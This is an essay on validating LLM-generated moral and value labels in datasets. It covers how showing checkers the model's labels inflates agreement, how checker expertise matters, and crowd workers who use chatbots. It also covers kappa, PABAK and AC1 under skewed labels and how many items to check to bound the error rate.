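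Hiding the model's labels doesn't always change agreement much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) gave two annotators 40 Polish texts with a model's answers on 24 emotion and tone labels. The annotators agreed with the model, and with each other, 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the answers again for the next 160 texts. The test was small, and the same two people did the blind round second, when they already knew how the model tended to label. Any team can run a similar test. The invented team could show the model's verdict on 150 of its 300 scenarios, chosen at random, and hide it on the other 150. If agreement were 91% with the verdict shown and around 80% with it hidden, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, and the team ought to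 publish the lower figure.

### Two studies of values and moral themes

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) collected both kinds of judgment but published a figure for only one. It labelled chatbot answers to provocative questions, such as how much a hitman costs, with the values behind them. Schwartz's ten values break down into 58 narrower items, and GPT-4 marked each answer as supporting, opposing or unrelated to each item. GPT-4 did this five times with differently worded prompts, and the majority verdict became the label. Three annotators with master's degrees in psychology saw an answer and revised its label only if the five runs disagreed too much. The dataset first had 5,000 labelled answers, and Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) later expanded it to 20,000.

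To test the labels, the three annotators first labelled 200 answers from scratch. GPT-4's runs with different prompts agreed with one another about as well as the annotators did, or slightly better, at roughly 0.65 for the 58 items and 0.72 for the ten values. The annotators then revised labels that GPT-4 had written, with what Yao and colleagues call "much higher consistency". They made few changes where GPT-4's own runs had agreed. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the labels are valid.

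However, the jump in consistency is nearly automatic. Suppose two checkers see the same labels and each changes 5% of them, never the same one. They still agree on 90% of the labels because both left those alone. Agreement after revision therefore mostly measures how little people changed. They may have changed little because GPT-4 was right, or because finding the flaw in a plausible list of 58 marks is tedious. The 200 blind sets could have helped separate these explanations by showing how often people who hadn't seen GPT-4's labels chose the same ones. Sending only the disputed answers to people has a similar weakness, since a mistake that GPT-4 makes under all five prompts looks like a confident label and never reaches a person.

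The highest agreement figure comes from a study of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025). GPT-4o assigned each tweet one of the six moral foundations that Jotautaitė and colleagues also used, or none. It also named who was acting and who was affected, and briefly explained each choice. Nine unpaid volunteers from the researchers' academic networks judged its output for 150 tweets by pressing yes or no. Those who pressed no then had to pick the right foundation and highlight the people or groups involved. Similar extra work made Beck and colleagues' participants reject labels less often.

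The volunteers' answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If that figure describes the yes-or-no answers, two volunteers differed on about one tweet in 300. Yet eight of the nine said the task would be hard or very hard without the model's labels, and Chetvergov and colleagues' two annotators, who saw no labels, agreed on only 62.4% of texts. People don't usually give identical answers to questions they find very hard, so the most likely explanation is that nearly all the volunteers were accepting the same suggestions.

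Islam and Goldwasser describe some disagreement among volunteers. GPT-4o labelled one angry tweet about leaky vaccines as sanctity. One volunteer accepted the label, another saw no moral content in the tweet, and a third chose care. The researchers settled such cases by discussion.

They also report that the model was right 90.79% of the time when volunteers read its explanations and 64.81% of the time when they did not. An answer counted as right if most volunteers accepted it, so the comparison measures how persuasive the explanations were as well as how good the labels were. The results table presents the two figures as two ways of prompting the model, so the labels themselves may also have differed. A persuasive explanation can contain things that the text doesn't. For a tweet reporting that the Pentagon would require vaccination for all troops, GPT-4o's label was "authority", and its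 explanation was that the Pentagon was protecting the troops' health. Islam and Goldwasser point out that the tweet only states a fact and mentions no such purpose.

Dataset builders can use model suggestions and still measure agreement blind if annotators label each item before seeing the model's label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they write, does this. The model's labels can't influence the agreement rate, but they still help catch oversights, such as an Italian sentence complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. An expert then reviews the items on which people and model differ. This review misses items on which both made the same mistake, so a team would want the expert to check a few randomly chosen agreed items too.

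### Four checks on one dataset

Rao and colleagues ran four human checks on NormAd-ETI, which together show how much the question checkers are asked matters. In one story, Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand at a dinner gathering. The listed country is India, the rule is that one should generally pass objects with the right hand or both hands, and the label is Yes, meaning that Alice behaved acceptably.

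| Checkers | Stories | What they saw | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Indian graduate students | 144 | Source norms, rule and value | Whether the rule and the value were sound | Kappa with GPT-4's filter of 1.0 and 0.86 |
| 69 crowd workers, three per story | 300 | All of this, plus the story and its label | Five questions about how the parts fit together | 84.2% approval on average, kappa 0.56 |
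| Two Indian graduate students | 480 | Story and rule | Yes, No or Neutral | 95.6% match with the labels, kappa 0.95 |
| Three students from each country | 36 (12 each for India, China and South Korea) | Story, value and country | Yes, No or Neutral | 91.6% match with the labels, alpha 0.45 |

The 144-story check tested the automatic filter, in which GPT-4 judged whether each rule came from the country's entry in the Cultural Atlas and whether each value was a fair generalisation of the rule. The students almost always agreed with GPT-4, which is good evidence that the filter worked as intended, but neither question was about the label.

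The crowd workers did judge the label, but their average of 84.2% covers five questions with widely different results. The majority of the three workers judged that 93% of the values fitted their rules, but that only 76% were relevant to the norms of the country. They judged the label correct in 87% of the 300 stories and wrong in about 39. The pay is one clue to how closely they looked. Rao and colleagues paid $0.30 per task, which worked out at more than $15 an hour. If one task covered one story, workers spent less than 72 seconds on five questions, including the time to read a country's norms.

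The two students, who labelled 480 stories without seeing the answers, matched the labels 95.6% of the time, more often than the workers who only had to approve them. The students could see the rule, which usually leaves just one defensible answer, so hiding the label makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues' blind annotators had similar help from a written rubric. The students also probably took more care than workers paid by the task. Showing checkers the label tends to raise agreement, but other features of a check can outweigh this effect.

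The 95.6% match shows only that the labels follow from the rules. Anyone who reads the rule about right hands will approve of Alice, even if the rule is false about India. (With only two students there is no majority when they disagree, and Rao and colleagues broke ties arbitrarily. With a kappa of 0.95 that affects only about 16 stories.)

Only the smallest check addresses whether the labels hold in the countries named. Students from India, China and South Korea saw a story from their own country with a general value, such as respect for others, and had to rely on their own knowledge of the custom. Most of them usually picked the published label, but they agreed with one another much less than the students who were given the rule. The three Indian students reached an alpha of 0.24. Twelve stories per country are too few to tell whether that reflects real variation in Indian etiquette or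 a few ambiguous stories, since a single story changes a country's result by eight points. The other 72 countries had no such check, so the evidence for their labels is the Cultural Atlas itself, which is based on interviews and review by community experts but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, records only each country's dominant customs.

### Who does the checking

Checkers with more training can give quite different answers from those with less. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) is a collection of passages, mainly from German debates, letters and interviews, in which annotators marked "moralizing", the use of a moral value to press a demand. Five people judged the same 150 passages, following the same detailed instructions as the models. Two student assistants, who had spent a few months on the project, found moralizing in 23–24% of the passages. The project lead and two doctoral researchers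 found it in 38% on average, and the models found it in 59%.

The three experts agreed with one another more than the students did, but the students' answers were closer to the models'. A team that validated the same machine labels with these students would therefore report better agreement than a team that used the experts. The project's explanation is that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition, and that people get used to the definition over time. The experts had also worked together for over a year, so some of their agreement may come from shared habits. Even the experts marked fewer passages as moralizing than the corpus's official labels, which count 73 of the 150 (49%).

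The gap between experts and others is sometimes narrower. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), outside experts differed from trained coders no more than the coders differed among themselves. But agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the language models disagreed, so hiring experts would not have settled the hard cases.

Several teams in the last section used their own authors as checkers. Authors know the definitions at least as well as any expert, but they also know which result they hope for. A single agreement figure can't show whether agreement came from their expertise or their hopes. A simple remedy is for the authors to label blind and publish their answers next to one outsider's.

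Checkers' attitudes to AI also matter. Beck and colleagues surveyed many of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those with a more favourable view of it let more errors through, while sceptics were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey behaved like the half more favourable to AI, and Beck and colleagues note that a typical project would get people like those in the unsurveyed group. They add that researchers rarely measure such traits. Projects often collect demographic information, but it predicted accuracy less well.

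The mix of checkers determines the answer when they are asked whether they personally agree, as in Sorensen and colleagues' second study, but it matters much less when they only have to apply a rule shown on the screen, as with NormAd-ETI's labels.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Human validation assumes that a human did the checking. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested this assumption with a short survey about drones and privacy on two crowdsourcing sites in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants at the end whether they had used AI. On Prolific, 4 of 50 participants (8%) showed signs of using a chatbot, compared with 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers for NormAd-ETI and the first ValuePrism study. All participants had approval ratings above 98%. About two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants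 also had internet addresses closely related to those of others, which may mean that some were working together.

These cases are only suspected, and the samples are small. Estimates also vary with the method. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they use language models for open-ended questions, whereas none of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to it. Xu and Malkin also summarise an earlier estimate of 33–46% for a text-summarising task on Mechanical Turk. ValuePrism and NormAd-ETI date from 2024 or before, so their workers may have relied on chatbots less than workers did in 2025.

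Xu and Malkin looked for chatbot use only in written answers, but most checks of moral labels ask people to click an answer. It is unclear how the suspected chatbot users handled multiple-choice questions, but they answered a simple comprehension question correctly only 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin had given the same question to three commercial chatbots, which all answered it correctly. They suggest that some of these workers used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

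A worker who clicks yes without reading raises an endorsement rate. One who clicks at random in a blind check lowers agreement, so the builders would at least notice a problem. Planting some labels known to be wrong would expose both. A worker who passes each scenario to a chatbot is harder to catch. That worker may reject the planted errors and agree with the synthetic labels in either kind of check, because one language model is then grading another. The usual defences don't help much. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to be using a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Disabling pasting also doesn't stop a worker from sending a chatbot a screenshot of a scenario and then clicking "wrong".

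## Percent agreement and chance-corrected agreement on skewed moral labels

An agreement figure can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, even if the people labeling are careful and work blind. Moral data often have such *skewed labels*, since most everyday conduct is acceptable. Suppose the invented team's checkers were careful and worked blind, and one checker labeled each of the 300 scenarios. Their labels and the model's would then form a two-by-two table.

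| | Person: "acceptable" | Person: "wrong" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: "acceptable" | 264 | 15 | 279 |
| Model: "wrong" | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

The team calculates percent agreement by adding the two cells where the labels match and dividing by the total: (264 + 9) / 300 = 91%. This correctly measures how often a person's label matches the model's, but nearly all of the matches are on "acceptable". People confirmed 264 of the model's 279 "acceptable" labels (95%) and only 9 of its 21 "wrong" labels (43%). They called 24 scenarios wrong, and the model labeled only 9 of those wrong. Anyone who uses the dataset to study wrongdoing is relying on "wrong" labels that people rejected more often than they accepted.

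A program that labelled every scenario "acceptable" without reading any of them would be a far worse labeller but would have scored higher. It would have matched the checkers on 276 of the 300 scenarios, or 92%.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this problem in 1960. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, *A*, with the agreement *E* that two labellers would reach if they kept their label frequencies but handed out the labels independently of each other:

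κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

In the invented benchmark, the model called 93% of the scenarios acceptable and the people called 92% acceptable. By chance, both would say "acceptable" on 0.93 × 0.92 = 85.6% of scenarios and "wrong" on 0.07 × 0.08 = 0.6%, so *E* is about 0.861. Observed agreement exceeds *E* by 0.049, and perfect agreement would exceed it by 0.139. Kappa is the ratio of these differences, 0.35, so the model and the people achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

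Suppose instead that the model had called 150 scenarios acceptable and 150 wrong, that people had also split almost evenly, and that the two still disagreed on 27. Percent agreement is again 91%, but *E* drops to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.82. People would have confirmed 136 of the 150 "wrong" labels.

Chance agreement also shrinks as the number of labels grows. The two people who labelled the Russian texts chose among ten values and agreed on 62.4% of the texts. If each used all ten values about equally often, they would have agreed on about 10% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.58. With two evenly used labels, the same 62.4% would give a kappa of 0.25.

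Cohen's formula covers two labellers, and *Fleiss' kappa* covers three or more. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) sets out the calculation step by step. *A* is the share of pairs of labellers who chose the same label for an item, averaged over all items. *E* is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given. The rest of the formula is the same.

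About 91% of ValuePrism's entries were rated unanimously, and nearly all the rest had a single objector. A unanimous entry scores 1. A two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. So *A* is 0.91 + 0.09 × 1/3 = 0.94. About 97% of all ratings were "good", so *E* is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942. The published kappa was only 0.04 because *A* and *E* are nearly equal.

The NormAd-ETI crowd workers approved a smaller share of what they saw, but their kappa of 0.56 shows that they tended to reject the same stories. If the team pooled its five questions, some of that 0.56 reflects differences between the questions. I would still trust these workers more to notice a bad label, despite the lower headline figure.

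*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. One divides the observed disagreement *D* by the disagreement *D*ₑ expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, and subtracts the result from 1:

α = 1 − *D* / *D*ₑ

For the invented benchmark, alpha is 1 − 0.09 / 0.139, or 0.35 again. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that with complete data, alpha differs from a Fleiss-type kappa only by a small correction for sample size. Alpha's advantages are that it can handle missing ratings, as when each checker sees only part of the sample, and that it lets a team count some disagreements as smaller than others. On a scale from −2 to +2, for instance, −2 against −1 can count for less than −2 against +2.

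### Two statistics that stay high under skew

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed *PABAK*, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, in 1993. They kept the kappa formula but fixed *E* at 0.5, whatever the label frequencies. The formula then reduces to

PABAK = 2*A* − 1

which is 0.82 for any two-label table with 91% agreement. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, give the equivalent form, under an older name, as the agreements minus the disagreements, divided by the total: (273 − 27) / 300. PABAK is therefore percent agreement on a different scale, and a reader who knows one can work out the other.

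*AC1* comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Gwet assumes that labellers guess on some items and are certain about the rest. When at least one of them guesses between two labels, they agree half the time. Gwet estimates how often guessing happens from the label frequencies, as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items that the two labellers give one of the labels. The estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and falls towards 0 as one label takes over. Half of it is the chance agreement:

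AC1 = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), with *E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In the invented benchmark *p* is 0.925, so Gwet's method implies guessing on about 28% of scenarios and chance agreement of about 14%, against 86% for kappa. AC1 comes out at 0.90. (With *k* labels, one adds up *p*(1 − *p*) over the labels and divides by *k* − 1.)

In the next table, agreement stays at 91% and only the frequency of the label "wrong" changes. The table assumes that the model and the people use "wrong" equally often.

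| Share labelled "wrong" | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 | "Wrong" labels that people confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 55% |
| 7.5% | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 10% |

When a label is rare, kappa is slightly lower than the share of rare labels that people confirm. AC1 rises slightly as that share falls sharply.

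### The dispute over low kappa

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) quotes two "paradoxes" of kappa that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high, as in the invented benchmark. The second is that kappa can rise when two labellers use the labels at different rates. If all 27 disagreements were scenarios that the model called acceptable and people called wrong, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.35 to 0.37, even though the model's errors would all run in one direction. Byrt and colleagues designed PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) to remove both effects.

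In Gwet's example, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people. One rater says no for two of the remaining seven, and the second rater says no for the other five, so they never agree that someone lacks the trait. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, which Gwet regards as the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

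Behind the example is an objection to kappa's *E*, which is calculated as if labellers drew every label at random. Moons and Vandervieren report that Gwet considers this premise unacceptable. A person who reads about a man kicking a dog and calls it wrong isn't guessing. Gwet also shows that if labellers are equally accurate on both labels, their rate of agreement doesn't depend on how common each label is, but their kappa falls to zero as one label disappears.

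Suppose 9 of the 300 scenarios really fit the team's definition of "wrong", and the model and the checkers each classify about 95% of those scenarios and about 95% of the rest correctly, making their mistakes independently. They would then agree on 91% of scenarios and have a kappa of about 0.35, as in the invented benchmark. If half the scenarios were "wrong", the same accuracy would give a kappa of 0.82. So a kappa of 0.35 can occur even when the model and the checkers are all rather good at the task.

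It is still compatible with bad labels. In the same example, the model would label about 22 scenarios as morally wrong, but only about 9 of them would be, because there are so many acceptable scenarios for it to misjudge. The crux of the dispute seems to me to be that Gwet's argument concerns how good the labellers are, while people who use a dataset depend on how good the labels are, and under heavy skew good labellers can still produce unreliable labels for the rare category.

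Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two independent labellers with the same label frequencies disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is why it rises with skew while kappa falls. In their most extreme case, two raters each give 90% of items the common label and never give the rare label to the same item. The raters agree on 80% of items, the least possible at those frequencies. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

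In value tagging, percent agreement and AC1 can both be high even when annotators never choose the same value. Suppose two people each tick one of Schwartz's ten values for every scenario and never tick the same one. Eight of the ten boxes match every time because both people left them empty, so percent agreement is 80% and AC1 is 0.76. Menzner and Leidner make a similar point with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Adding more animals to the list of options raises agreement, since everybody leaves them unticked, but it doesn't settle which animal the drawing shows.

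The lazy program from earlier gets a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.91, slightly higher than the AC1 of the model that reads the scenarios. Two programs that each print "acceptable" at random 92.5% of the time would have an AC1 of 0.84 with each other.

Supporters of AC1 have other evidence, but much of it assumes what is in dispute. Gwet reports that AC1 has less bias than its rivals. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measures bias against a "true" value defined within the same framework, so AC1 would be expected to come closest. Silveira and Siqueira calculated ten coefficients for all 1,028,789 two-by-two tables with up to 68 items, and recommend PABAK's equivalent first and AC1 a close second. They judged the coefficients partly by whether the values matched an intuitive reading of each table, but supporters and critics of AC1 disagree about the intuitive reading of skewed tables.

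Skew alone doesn't force kappa down. With the same totals in the invented table, kappa would have been 0.93 if people had confirmed all 21 of the model's "wrong" labels. But skew leaves few cases that bear on the rare label. At least one side said "wrong" in only 36 of the 300 scenarios, and kappa depends heavily on how often the two sides agreed on those 36. Moons and Vandervieren quote a reply to Gwet that makes a similar point, that high reliability is very difficult to achieve "in a very homogeneous population". A low kappa fairly reflects how little evidence the sample contains that the model can pick out wrongdoing.

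A benchmark usually needs to test whether a model can tell the rare label from the common one. A model that always answered "acceptable" would match 93% of the invented team's labels, so the rare label provides most of the information about which models are better. The critics are right that 0.35 doesn't prove careless labelling, but replacing it with 0.90 makes it harder to see that the "wrong" labels are unreliable.

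### When everybody approves

Labels can be so skewed that kappa is undefined. This happened with CulturalPersonas (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025), a set of 3,000 questions for testing whether language models express personality as people in a given country do. GPT-4o extracted ten cultural norms for each of six countries from academic articles. It then wrote scenarios based on the norms, and questions with five answers ranked from high to low on a personality trait. Those rankings are synthetic labels. For each country, two students who had grown up in that country judged whether each norm was relevant there, matched 10 scenarios to their norms, and judged 50 questions and the order of their answers.

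In some countries both students approved all ten norms, so observed agreement was 1. Chance agreement was also 1, because two people who always say yes are bound to agree. Kappa is then 0/0, which is undefined. Dey and colleagues explain this in a footnote and report plain agreement rates for every task. For the norms, these rates were 0.9 or above in all six countries.

That was a reasonable choice, because a chance-corrected figure would have added nothing to the 100% agreement. Kappa is undefined when both students approve every norm, and PABAK and AC1 would both be exactly 1. With ten norms, an agreement rate of 0.9 means that the students differed on one. If one student approved all ten and the other rejected one, kappa would be 0. Planted errors, such as a few norms attributed to the wrong country, would have shown whether the students were willing to reject anything, and kappa would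 probably have been defined.

The matching task, by contrast, required choosing one of ten norms, so agreement by chance was unlikely. Percent agreement and kappa would therefore have been nearly the same.

### Two statistics side by side

*The Moralization Corpus* uses a better-balanced sample of 150 passages and reports both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK. Fleiss' kappa is one to two points lower on average, and the two statistics follow the same pattern across every comparison of people and models. They stay close because neither label was rare, with moralizing passages making up between 23% and 59% of the sample, depending on who judged. Reporting both lets readers see that the choice of statistic made little difference.

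The corpus is more skewed outside the test set, where about 18% of passages contain moralizing. When two annotators first sorted the passages, their Cohen's kappa was 0.71. If each of them marked about 18% as moralizing, they agreed on about 91% of passages. The invented team had the same percent agreement but half the kappa. The two annotators must have agreed on most of the passages that either of them marked.

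Neither percent agreement nor chance-corrected agreement shows which label raters agree on. At least four of the five people agreed on "moralizing" for 22% of the passages and on "not moralizing" for 57%. The models were each run with several prompts, and at least 80% of the runs agreed on "moralizing" for just over 40% of the passages and on "not moralizing" for 24%. Overall, the models agreed with one another about as well as the people did, so a single coefficient for each group would have hidden this difference.

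### "Fair", "substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), by Landis and Koch. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

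Other scales use different cutoffs. Silveira and Siqueira compare three scales, and the invented team's kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on two and "poor" on the third, which Fleiss devised. A small change in the data can also change the description. If two of the team's 27 disagreements had been agreements on "wrong", kappa would have been 0.42, or "moderate", while percent agreement would have risen by less than a percentage point.

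The words become misleading when people attach them to other statistics. The invented team's table is "fair" by kappa but "almost perfect" by PABAK or AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, because AC1 tends to be much higher than kappa for the same data. They call it "whitewashing" to urge researchers to switch to AC1 and keep the old words. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a guide that offers AC1 as an alternative for rare diseases, also calls applying the scale to AC1 inappropriate.

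The same problem arises with PABAK. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues had two bilingual speakers check Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) prompts for *RupeeBias* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pay in India. The paper reports "almost-perfect" agreement, with a PABAK of 0.97 to 1.00. For yes-or-no judgments, 0.97 means the speakers agreed 98.5% of the time. Two people who accept nearly everything will agree that often even if they object to different prompts.

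### What to publish

The full table of counts is the most useful thing a team can publish, because a reader can calculate every statistic in this section from it. The table has four numbers for two labels and nine for three, as in NormAd-ETI. The next best thing is to publish each labeller's label frequencies with the percent agreement. For a two-label task, these are enough to calculate Cohen's kappa, but percent agreement alone is not.

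Reports should give agreement on each label alongside the overall figure. One simple measure is the F1 score, which Schroeder and colleagues used for their tags. It is twice the number of items on which both sides chose the label, divided by the total number of times the two sides chose it. For the invented benchmark, that gives 2 × 264 / (279 + 276), or 95%, for "acceptable" and 2 × 9 / (21 + 24), or 40%, for "wrong". The team could then write, "People confirmed 264 of the model's 279 'acceptable' labels and 9 of its 21 'wrong' labels (91% agreement, Cohen's kappa 0.35)."

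Separate figures matter even more where each text can carry several value tags. Menzner and Leidner show that an overall Fleiss-type coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate tags, with weights of 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of texts with the tag. A tag on half the texts counts about 13 times as much as a tag on 2% of them, so a model could get a rare value wrong every time and barely change the result. They advise teams that want one headline statistic to choose it in advance and report at least one alternative, since it is easy to pick the most flattering one afterwards, and the invented team's options ranged from 0.35 to 0.90.

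Teams that show checkers the model's label can publish the same table if they record which label each checker saw. With two labels, a checker who rejects "wrong" has in effect chosen "acceptable". With ten values, checkers who reject a label also have to say which value they would have chosen. Otherwise the table will show that they rejected "security" but not which value they thought the text expressed.

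## How many items must be checked to bound the error rate

If the hypothetical team drew its 300 scenarios at random, it can estimate a range for the error rate among all 10,000 labels, including the 9,700 that nobody checked. An error here is a label that the checkers would reject, so the range covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. Careless checkers or a leading question would distort the range just as they distort the 91%.

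### From 27 disagreements to a range

Let *p* be the share of the 10,000 labels that checkers would dispute if they checked them all. The team doesn't know *p*, but it can test candidate values against its results. In a random sample of *n* labels, the number of disputed labels follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. The number of disputed labels has an average of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

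If *p* were 10%, a sample of 300 would contain 30 disputed labels on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so finding 27 would not be surprising. If *p* were 15%, the average would be 45 and the standard deviation 6.2, so 27 would be almost three standard deviations too low. If *p* were 5%, 27 would be more than three standard deviations too high. A *95% confidence interval* is the set of values of *p* that pass this kind of test, with the cutoff chosen so that the test excludes the true rate for about one sample in 20.

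Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps every *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate *p̂*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the limits. With *X* errors in *n* items and *z* = 1.96, they are

(*X* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n* / (*n* + *z*²)] × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

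For 27 errors in 300 labels, the interval is 9.5% ± 3.3 points, or 6.3% to 12.8%. In the full benchmark, that is about 630 to 1,280 disputed labels. The midpoint is slightly above the observed 9% because the formula effectively adds about two errors and two correct labels to the sample.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. The upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain 27 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would contain 27 or more only 2.5% of the time. Statistical software calculates both from the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile with parameters *X* and *n* − *X* + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile with parameters *X* + 1 and *n* − *X*. For the team, the limits are 6.0% and 12.8%.

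Statisticians disagree about whether to use the Wilson or the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because it often covers the true rate much more than 95% of the time, and they prefer Wilson's for small samples. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, replies that Clopper–Pearson's coverage never falls below 95%, which some regulators require, and calculates that this guarantee makes the interval longer by about 1/*n*. For 300 items, that is a third of a percentage point, so the team can use either.

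The 95% interval in most introductory textbooks, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is a poor choice because it can fail badly when errors are rare, as dataset builders hope they are. Brown and colleagues calculated that when the true error rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. When a sample has no errors, the formula gives 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the whole dataset is certain to be free of errors.

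A clean sample does put a limit on the error rate, and the limit is easy to derive. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random items contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. Had the checkers accepted all 300 labels, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 labels in the benchmark. (The rule is one-sided. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is nearer 3.7/*n*.)

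Which end of an interval matters depends on the claim. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, wanted to show that established benchmarks, with labels that people had supplied, contain mistakes. They checked 160 items from each of four benchmarks and found error rates between 6% and 21%. They also reported the lower Clopper–Pearson limits, 3.0% to 15.8%, which is the cautious choice for that claim. (Experts re-examined only the items on which a group of language models disputed the label, so the count leaves out any mistake that the models shared.)

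Builders who vouch for their labels must show that the error rate is low, so they should publish the upper limit instead. The invented team can say that checkers would dispute at most about 13% of its labels. To claim an error rate below 10% from a sample of 300, the team could have no more than 19 disagreements.

### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

None of these formulas contains *N*, the number of items in the dataset, because they assume that the sample is a tiny part of it. When it isn't, the *finite-population correction* multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), since the answers for the checked items are already known. For 300 scenarios out of 10,000, the factor is 0.985, and the interval shrinks only from 6.3–12.8% to 6.3–12.7%. The correction becomes useful when people check a large share of the dataset. If the benchmark had only 600 scenarios, the same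 result would give an interval of 7.0–11.6%.

To plan a check, a team can run the sum backwards. It chooses a margin of error *M* and a guess at *p*, then calculates

*n*₀ = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*², and *n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*)

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, so a team that cannot estimate its error rate can assume 50% as the worst case. A margin of 5 points then requires checking 385 items. If the expected accuracy is 96%, a margin of 1 point requires about 1,475. As the table shows, the number required depends little on the dataset.

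| Items in the dataset | To check for ±5 points, worst case | To check for ±1 point at 96% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 278 | 597 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 1,286 |
| 100,000 | 383 | 1,454 |
| 1,000,000 | 385 | 1,474 |

Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, used this calculation on a grammatical task, sorting uses of the verb "consider" in two centuries of American English. They checked 1,454 of 99,406 machine labels in one set and 1,428 of 44,527 in a second set less than half the size. In *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, the builders checked 385 pairs of queries and songs, a number they got from the worst-case formula.

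Many teams check a fixed percentage instead. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covers about 98,000 social media posts about US elections, of which people labelled 1,000. It cites simulations in which labelling about 1% was enough, provided that the human labellers agreed well with one another. A sample of 1,000 is indeed good, with a margin of about 3 points at worst, but that is because it contains 1,000 posts. One per cent of the invented benchmark would be 100 scenarios, with a margin of 10 points, and 1% of NormAd-ETI would be 26 stories. (Tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator often need only about 100 items, but they answer a different question.)

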